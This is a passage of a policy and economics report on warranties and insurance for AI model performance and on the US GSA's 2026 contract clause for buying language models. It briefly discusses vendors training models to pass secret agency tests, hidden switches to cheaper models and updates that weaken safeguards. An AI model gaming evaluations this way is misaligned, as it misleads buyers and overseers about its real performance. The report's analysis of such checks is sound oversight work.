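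One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) lists a premium of 3 to 5 percent of the model's subscription fee for the earlier arrangement, plus a separate charge of $10,000 to $20,000 for testing the model. Insuring a $200,000 subscription would have cost $6,000 to $10,000 a year, plus the test. Armilla would pay at most the model's annual cost, so a customer with that subscription that lost $2 million would have recovered no more than $200,000.

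| | aiSure for vendors | Mosaic with aiSure | Armilla's 2024 sample terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | Vendor | Vendor | Customer |
| Trigger | Model misses the guaranteed performance | Model misses the guaranteed performance | Model misses its accuracy or fairness targets, and the vendor has had time to fix it |
| Basis of the threshold | Past results and a review of how the vendor builds and updates the model | The vendor's guarantee, checked against past results | Armilla's own assessment |
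| Main exclusions | Policy wording not public | Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment, left to other policies | Outages, cyberattacks, misuse, poor input data, and updates that change performance |

The threshold varies from model to model. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property valuation might have to fall within 10 percent of the sale price, or an inspection system might have to find 95 percent of defects. The insurer needs past data showing how the model's predictions compared with actual outcomes.

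Munich Re uses such data to estimate how much the model's performance is likely to vary, according to Emerj. Suppose a fraud detector's miss rate next year will probably be about 1.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the possible results follow a normal curve, the detector has a 0.6 percent chance of missing more than 2 percent of frauds and a 16 percent chance of missing more than 1.7 percent. An insurer would charge much more to back a promise of at most 1.7 percent than one of at most 2 percent. A low premium may only mean that the promise is easy to keep, so it helps a customer to ask how the threshold compares with the model's usual performance.

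### A claim, step by step

Suppose the vendor guarantees a bank that its detector will miss at most 2 percent of fraudulent payments in a year. The bank receives 20,000 fraudulent payments, and the detector misses 700 of them, or 3.5 percent. Each miss costs the bank $250. If the contract pays only for misses above the agreed rate, the vendor owes

ℓ × max(0, m − qn),

where ℓ is the loss per miss, m is the number of misses, q is the agreed miss rate and n is the number of fraudulent payments. The guarantee allowed 400 misses, so the vendor owes $250 × 300, or $75,000. If the policy has a deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears) of $15,000, the insurer pays the other $60,000. The bank bears $100,000 for the first 400 misses.

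A contract could instead pay for every miss once the rate exceeds 2 percent. The bank would receive $175,000, but the 401st miss alone would cost the vendor $100,250, so the two sides could dispute a single payment.

Other guarantees use a simpler formula. Customers of TWAICE, a German company that estimates the health of electric car batteries, receive eight times what they paid if an estimate is off by more than 2 percent, according to Carrier Management (2022). In the article, this means eight times the price of the battery, but eight times the fee for the estimate seems more likely.

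In an ordinary negligence claim, the bank would have to show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, which could require expert evidence about the vendor's code and training data. Under the guarantee, the vendor's care doesn't matter because it promised a result. The Mosaic policy pays out without any allegation of negligence, according to Souter, in *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*. Bertram calls it "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays a fixed sum when a measurement such as wind speed reaches a set level, whatever the damage. Mosaic's policy is also triggered by a measurement, but it pays for actual losses, so the bank would still have to prove the $250 loss.

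An insured warranty works best when the right answer becomes known soon and without special checks. A home valuation can be checked against the sale price, and a fraud detector against cardholders' reports of payments they did not make. Predictions of loan defaults take longer to check. In 2025 Munich Re and Armilla each announced cover for the same model, which MKIII sells to credit unions to predict whether borrowers will default. Munich Re's *Case Study* describes insurance for losses that MKIII incurs from inaccurate predictions, while Armilla AI (2025) promises compensation if accuracy falls below levels it has verified. Neither company appears to have published the threshold or the payment formula. A borrower may default in the third year of a loan, so a one-year guarantee would have to allow late claims or use an early sign such as missed payments.

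Exclusions can also bring back the arguments about cause that a measured trigger is supposed to avoid. Under Armilla's sample terms, a vendor and customer could agree that a model had missed its target and still dispute whether the customer's incomplete data caused the shortfall.

### When conditions or the model change

An insurer that relies on a model's past results has to allow for drift. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, distinguishes two forms. The mix of inputs the model receives, P(X), can change, and so can the relationship between an input X and its correct answer Y, P(Y|X).

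An insurer could use old test results to calculate in advance how a change in the mix of frauds would affect a detector's miss rate, and charge for that risk. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of domestic frauds and 5 percent of foreign ones. If 10 percent of frauds are foreign, it misses 1.4 percent overall. If the foreign share rises to 40 percent, it misses 2.6 percent and breaches the guarantee, even though it detects each kind of fraud as well as before. But if criminals learn to imitate ordinary purchases, the old results no longer show how often the detector will miss fraud.

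Policies differ in which changes after delivery they cover. Munich Re's *aiSure* lists data drift and changes in borrowers' behaviour among the risks it covers for MKIII. Armilla's 2024 sample terms excluded vendor updates that changed the model's performance, although such updates are among the most likely causes of a new fault.

Many AI products are built on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may update without warning. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* proposes that the insurer could pause the guarantee when it expects or detects a serious decline in the underlying model, change the threshold, or change the fee. These measures limit the insurer's losses, but a pause leaves the customer without cover when the model is most likely to fail. A customer could ask for cover to continue for 30 days after notice of a pause, to allow time to switch the model off.

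Another difficulty is that US states regulate insurance, and a vendor's warranty can count as insurance if it covers too much. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) advises vendors to exclude chance events outside their reasonable control. A new kind of fraud could be such an event, so a vendor that follows this advice might exclude some of the drift its customers most want covered.

### Whether the vendor still gains by fixing faults

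Insurance weakens the incentive that a warranty creates. In the earlier example, a vendor with $250,000 at risk gained by making a $30,000 repair, because the repair reduced its expected payments by $40,000. Now suppose an insurer pays everything above a deductible D. If the premium doesn't depend on whether the vendor makes the repair, the repair saves the vendor only

(p₀ − p₁) × d × D.

With a $50,000 deductible, that is 0.20 × 0.80 × $50,000, or $8,000. The repair would be worthwhile only if the deductible exceeded $187,500, three quarters of the loss.

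| Terms | Vendor's saving from the $30,000 repair |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $40,000 |
| Full insurance, fixed premium | $0 |
| $50,000 deductible, fixed premium | $8,000 |
| $50,000 deductible, and a claim adds $60,000 to later premiums | $17,600 |
| $50,000 deductible, and the insurer verifies the repair and lowers the premium by $32,000 | $40,000 |

As with a bond, the arrangement in the last row restores the full incentive only if the insurer can verify the repair. An insurer can also refuse cover until the vendor fixes the fault, which works if customers won't buy the product without the insurance.

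Armilla's 2024 terms had no deductible, and the customer was the policyholder. Under the terms listed, a vendor could ignore a fault, let Armilla refund the customer, and lose nothing directly. The vendor would still risk losing the customer, and Armilla could have refused to cover the model again.

Insurance may also make customers less careful. Munich Re tells vendors that a guarantee can replace long proofs of concept (POCs), the trials before a full purchase, asking "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" Armilla makes a similar claim about pilots at credit unions. One thorough test by an insurer could be better than many poor ones by customers, but it would have missed much of the wide variation in how Epic's sepsis model performed across hospitals.

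### Evidence that insurers demand tests and repairs

Insurers test models before covering them. According to Prosiegel's presentation, Munich Re examines a vendor's data, training, monitoring and updating, then checks how the model's results vary over time and under stress. For products built on another company's model, Munich Re says it requires stricter monitoring and work to improve the model. Armilla tests models for accuracy, fairness and robustness.

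These accounts come from companies selling insurance, and they give little detail about faults that anyone repaired as a result. In Armilla AI's *AI Insurance*, executives of three vendors praise Armilla but don't mention any fault it found. One says it helped sales, another says it made their business more attractive to customers, and the third says it met a client's demand for an audit.

The clearest requirement for repairs is in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Its more than 50 requirements cover risks such as data leaks and unauthorised actions. According to Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited, AIUC first helps the vendor fix any gaps, then attacks the agent as a real adversary might, and the auditor reviews the evidence. Audits are annual, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several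 kinds of outside test required at least every three months. A vendor that updates its agent every month could still release two versions between tests.

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said that insurers can often make vendors take particular steps, and that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). A large enough discount would work like the last row of the table. But no independent study appears to have compared certified agents with uncertified ones.

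AIUC's position is awkward because it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. Zeltser compares this to companies buying credit ratings for their own debt before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. How much depends on who pays the claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AIUC as a managing general agent, a company that arranges and sells policies backed by other insurers. After a $1 million claim, AIUC might therefore lose some future business while its backers paid the claim. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring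 AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk also has capital at stake. AIUC's arrangement would only partly meet that aim.

### The missing claims data

Only the insurers can tell how much these policies have paid out. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this type of cover already had claims experience but gave no figures. Leung and colleagues reviewed public documents on 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no published loss history for any of the AI policies. For weapon warranties, by contrast, GAO found enough price and claims data to show that they returned little of what they cost.

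Leung and colleagues also cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found none caused by model drift, although seven of the insurance products cover drift. Drift may still cause harm that goes unreported, because a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news, and a customer that does not measure performance may never notice. The lack of reported incidents leaves insurers with little public evidence for pricing the risk and customers with little for judging the price.

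### One fault, many policyholders

A faulty update to one AI model could make thousands of insured products worse on the same day. Insurers therefore face the same problem as a surety whose vendors all build on one model.

The effect on an insurer is large even if claims are only slightly related. Suppose it sells n policies, each with a probability p of a claim of size L in a given year, and the correlation between any two policies is ρ. The standard deviation of its average claim cost per policy is

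L × √( p(1 − p) × [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)] ).

If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 2 percent chance of a $100,000 claim, it expects to pay an average of $2,000 per policy. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of that average is about $440, and it shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. If the correlation between claims is 0.05, the standard deviation is about $3,160, and it never falls below $3,130 however many policies the insurer sells. The insurer would then have to hold much more capital and charge for it.

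Insurers also face related losses from hurricanes, but Leung and colleagues argue that AI is harder to insure because a faulty model may have no obvious start and no agreed scale of severity, unlike a storm, which has a name, a date and a measurable strength. This makes it difficult to write a catastrophe bond for AI failures, since investors in such a bond lose their money if a defined disaster happens. They expect simpler arrangements first, such as customers keeping a second model ready, and then pools in which companies from one industry insure each other. They expect a government guarantee to come last, probably only after a major loss.

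For now, insurers mainly limit their potential losses. Munich Re bases its price on how much customers use the model, caps each guarantee and requires regular reports, which could reveal a growing problem early. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses spread across many insurers' customers. They predict that insurers will add special limits or exclusions for failures by a model provider.

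Such limits protect the insurer by leaving more of the loss with customers. Suppose a single fault means that the fraud detector's vendor owes $75,000 to each of its 1,000 bank customers, or $75 million in total. If one policy with a $15 million limit covers all the guarantees, it would pay a fifth of that, and the vendor would probably be unable to pay the rest. A customer needs to know whether it has its own limit or shares one with the vendor's other customers.

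### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Specialist AI cover matters more as other insurance covers less. Companies have often assumed that their existing policies would pay for AI mistakes because nothing in the wording ruled them out. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. By April only a few had started to, according to Lerner's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, and an executive at Zurich said that most policies did not need new wording.

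W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of policy, including those that cover company directors and professional errors. Leung and colleagues judged that it excluded 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers are narrowing cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies separately, so a company could hold all four and still have no cover for a particular AI loss. Ropes & Gray points out that even without an exclusion, a cyber policy usually covers security incidents and data breaches, and a wrong answer from a chatbot is neither.

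A vendor that loses its ordinary insurance cover has more of its own money at stake, but its customers may go unpaid if it has few assets. A customer that relies on that cover should therefore check the vendor's policy at each renewal, because cover in place when it signed the contract may be gone a year later.

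## The US government's 2026 contract clause for language models

Anyone who buys an AI model or insures its performance needs to know when the vendor changes it. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government can use, has had a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for buying large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause gives agencies notice of some model changes, time to try a replacement model and the right to run their own tests, but it puts very little of the vendor's money at stake.

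### What the clause covers

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when an agency buys an LLM, or a product with an LLM as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not cover LLMs that a contractor uses only internally.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule after public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA has not announced dates for that process. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, may also add the clause to existing contracts.

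GSA published two drafts of the clause first. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI and allowed only American systems. It also barred a system from refusing requests because of its vendor's policies. In June, GSA dropped that ban and softened the rule on foreign AI, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

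| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts under which an LLM processes government data | Purchases of LLMs, or of products in which an LLM is a material feature |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Reasonable efforts to answer factually |
| Agency can suspend use | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |
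| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |
| Vendor must report within 72 hours | Security incidents | Any known breach of the clause | Material violations of the clause |

### Notices and tests after delivery

Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models side by side. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft had the same periods but did not define "major" or "minor". If the contractor decides which label applies, it can halve the agency's testing time by calling a large change minor.

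If a material change makes the model's answers worse or less truthful, increases bias or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must tell the agency within seven days of identifying it, even if the model's name stays the same. Suppose a contractor updates its model on 2 March and discovers on 20 April that the update weakened a safeguard. It has until 27 April to tell the agency, which by then will have used the weaker model for eight weeks. A contractor that never tests its updates may never identify the problem, and so may never have to report it.

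The 72-hour rule has a similar weakness, because a contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer, and the report could be the first step towards losing the contract. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows that the June draft required notice of any known breach. Limiting the duty to material violations spares contractors from reporting trivial ones but lets them decide which violations are trivial. None of the published accounts of the clause mentions reduced penalties for a vendor that finds and reports its own fault.

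This makes the agency's right to test more important. The agency can run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, as the contractor has configured it, and not just on a separate demonstration copy. The contractor must make its best efforts to provide the necessary tools, whereas the March draft required it to provide them. An agency that ran the same test every week could have caught the weakened safeguard in early March. VA, by contrast, had to rely on Oracle's figures to judge how well its health record was working.

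The March draft let the agency keep its tests secret and treated them as government data, which the vendor could not use to train models. This makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass the tests without improving its other answers. But a vendor told only that its score fell from 94 to 88 percent may not know what to fix. An agency could solve this by releasing some of the failed cases and replacing them with new ones before the next test.

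The clause also requires a summary of certain steps if the system records them, including which model handled a request and where the system looked for information. These records could help establish who caused a failure or reveal a hidden switch to a cheaper model.

### One model replacement, day by day

The notice periods are shorter than they look when the contractor doesn't control the model. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Suppose an agency uses the old model to sort benefit applications and buys it through an integrator (a company that builds services on other companies' models) under a contract that already contains the GSA clause.

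When another company retires the model, the integrator has five business days to pass on the notice. It must then use its best efforts to provide access to the successor model as soon as it is available. In this case, the 30-day period is a target rather than a requirement.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Anthropic announces the retirement |
| 7 October | Last day for the integrator to tell the agency |
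| 31 October | Last day to open access if the agency is to have 30 days with both models |
| 20 November | Agency decides, leaving ten days to switch |
| 30 November | Anthropic retires the old model |

The integrator therefore has 24 days after its notice to connect the new model and open access to it. If it finishes on 14 November, the agency has six days to test the model before deciding.

The agency then runs the same applications through both models. Suppose the old model gets 940 of 1,000 right and the new one gets 920. Both agree with the correct answer in most cases, so the useful information is in the cases where only one model is right. Let b be the number that only the old model gets right and c the number that only the new one does. If the models are equally good, b and c should be similar, and

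z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

should exceed 1.96 in either direction only about 5 percent of the time. If b is 45 and c is 25, z is 2.39, so the agency has fairly strong evidence that the new model is worse on its applications. With only 200 cases and the same proportions (9 and 5), z is 1.07, and the agency could not tell.

If the agency instead tested each model on a different set of 1,000 applications and got the same two scores, z would be about 1.75, too low to rule out chance. An agency that misses the period of joint access can compare the models on the same cases only if it saved the old model's answers.

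The agency can reject the successor but can't keep the old model. It could ask the integrator to adjust the instructions it gives the new model, move to another company's model, or return the work to its staff until something better is ready. Each of these options takes time, so an agency that wants a real choice should prepare its test cases before any notice arrives. Its testing software can also be discontinued. OpenAI scheduled its Evals testing service to shut down on 30 November too.

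### Which remedies involve money

The March draft contained no holdback, service credit or outcome-based payment, and the published accounts of the final clause describe none. The only payment specific to the clause is for decommissioning costs, for which the contractor is liable if the agency terminates the contract for cause (because of the contractor's failure). These costs could include moving data out of the system and switching it off. The liability came from Executive Order 14319 (2025), which directed agencies to charge these costs to vendors that broke its neutrality rules and did not correct the problem in time.

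The final clause caps the liability at 25 percent of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000. If decommissioning cost $800,000, the agency would pay the remaining $300,000. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

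A liability that depends on termination gives the vendor little reason to fix ordinary faults, because agencies seldom want to abandon a system their staff rely on. Suppose again that a $30,000 repair would cut the probability of failure from 30 to 10 percent, and that the agency would detect and attribute four failures in five. If the agency terminates after one in 20 of those, and decommissioning costs reach the cap, the repair saves the vendor

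0.20 × 0.80 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $4,000.

If the vendor lost a 10 percent holdback after every detected failure, only $200,000 would be at risk, but the repair would save the vendor $32,000, enough to make the repair worthwhile.

Suspending use can cost the vendor more, depending on how the agency pays. If an agency pays by use and normally spends $100,000 a month, a two-month suspension costs the vendor $200,000 in revenue. With a prepaid subscription, the vendor may lose nothing. The final wording gives agencies more freedom to suspend use but no longer ties the end of a suspension to the vendor's repair. A vendor therefore has less assurance that fixing the fault will restore its income.

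General contract remedies fill some of the gap. Under clause 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard terms for commercial purchases, the government can require the contractor to redo faulty work at no extra charge. If redoing the work would not correct the defect, the government can seek a lower price. It must act within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect, or should have discovered it, and before the item changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. A vendor that updates its model every few weeks might argue that the item has already changed substantially.

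The standard terms also include a promise that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, but they normally exclude liability for consequential damages, such as the cost of wrong benefit decisions. To get a price reduction, the agency would have to show that the model failed to meet the contract, which is difficult if the contract doesn't set an error rate. An agency can also decline to renew, or give the contractor a poor performance rating that other agencies will see.

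An agency can add stronger payment terms to its own order. On a $2 million order, it could hold back $50,000 each quarter and pay it only if the system's score stayed within two percentage points of its score at acceptance. A vendor will not want to lose $50,000 over a secret test, so an outside evaluator could run the test, or the agency could disclose each quarter's test cases after scoring them and use new ones the next quarter.

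### Federal and European guidance

Federal policy allows terms that reward safety after delivery. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), GSA wrote the clause under M-25-22, a 2025 Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum that told agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts. The memorandum calls for continued testing and for notice before a vendor adds new AI features, whereas the clause's seven-day notice can arrive long after a change. The memorandum also encourages performance-based contracting, but the clause does not tie any payment to performance. A second OMB memorandum, M-26-04, concerns the neutrality rules.

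The European Union's model clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are voluntary for public buyers. They come in a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter version for others. The full version follows the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, so it covers how a supplier should manage risk in more detail than GSA's clause does. But buyers attach the clauses to a main contract, which has to settle acceptance, payment and liability. If a city used the clauses without adding its own payment terms, its supplier could have detailed safety duties but no payment that depended on meeting them.

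Leaving a vendor is also easier if the agency can take its data with it. GSA's March draft required open formats and tools for exporting conversations, documents and other content. At the end of the contract, the contractor must also delete government data and any custom work, including the weights of models it fine-tuned (trained further) for the agency, unless the agency directs otherwise. Even with open formats, an agency that had spent $300,000 on fine-tuning might have to spend it again with the next vendor, because one company's fine-tuning rarely works on another company's model.

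### Objections and GSA's reply

Contractors objected that GSA was making them responsible for models they do not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use or integrate other companies' LLMs. It said they cannot force a model provider to disclose how it built its model, to stop its staff from reviewing content, or to change its standard terms. The association wanted a safe harbour under which contractors would not be liable for breaches caused by a provider's refusal to cooperate.

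The complaint about cost is fair, since a small integrator can't negotiate with a large AI company as an equal. But a complete safe harbour could leave nobody with money at risk, because the agency usually has no contract with the model provider and the integrator would be excused whenever the provider refused. An integrator can at least choose among providers, and it has more reason to choose one that promises notice and testing if its own money is at risk. A narrower exception could excuse integrators that had secured the promise in writing and promptly passed on every notice.

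Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that the June draft could exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the contractor that uses it. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called some of the clause's obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked GSA to phase it in.

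GSA accepted several of these points. The duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, as Nvidia had urged, and contractors need only make their best efforts to vet them. Fully open models are exempt from the foreign-control requirements that contractors must pass down, but models whose makers publish only the weights are not. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had changed the clause to reduce duplicated work and suit commercial practice. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that by October some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

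Federal use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from their purchases and apply them to later ones. If agencies record how often vendors gave notice on the first orders, how long both models were available and what the tests found, GSA will have evidence for the permanent rule.

### When the buyer fears the vendor's access

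A vendor that has to repair a model after delivery needs some access to it, and often to examples of its mistakes. The March draft restricted both. People at the vendor could look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents, and the vendor had to log each occasion. If the vendor fine-tuned the model for an agency, the result was for the government's exclusive use, so the vendor could not give the same repair to other customers. This removed one of its main advantages over an engine maker. The final clause lets hosting, support, security and maintenance companies use government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

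The Pentagon has treated a vendor's influence over its own model as a danger in itself. Its dispute with Anthropic reportedly began with an ultimatum that the company allow the military to use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a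 parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

A buyer can reduce this danger and still receive repairs by running the model on its own computers and checking each update before installing it. However, the old fault continues during the check. If it causes 20 wrong decisions a day and the check takes ten days, the delay allows 200 more. Suppose 5 percent of updates contain a new fault that would cause 10,000 wrong decisions before anyone noticed. If the check catches four in five of these faults, it prevents an average of 400 wrong decisions per update. The check is worthwhile in this example, but it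 would not be if it took more than 20 days.

The payment terms have to allow for the delay. If a vendor supplies a working repair and the agency spends ten days checking it, the vendor should not lose its holdback for errors the model makes during those days. The vendor should still pay for errors made before the repair arrived and for any new fault the repair introduces. If the agency refuses all updates, it takes over most of the risk that the model will become outdated and can't reasonably expect the vendor to keep guaranteeing the results.
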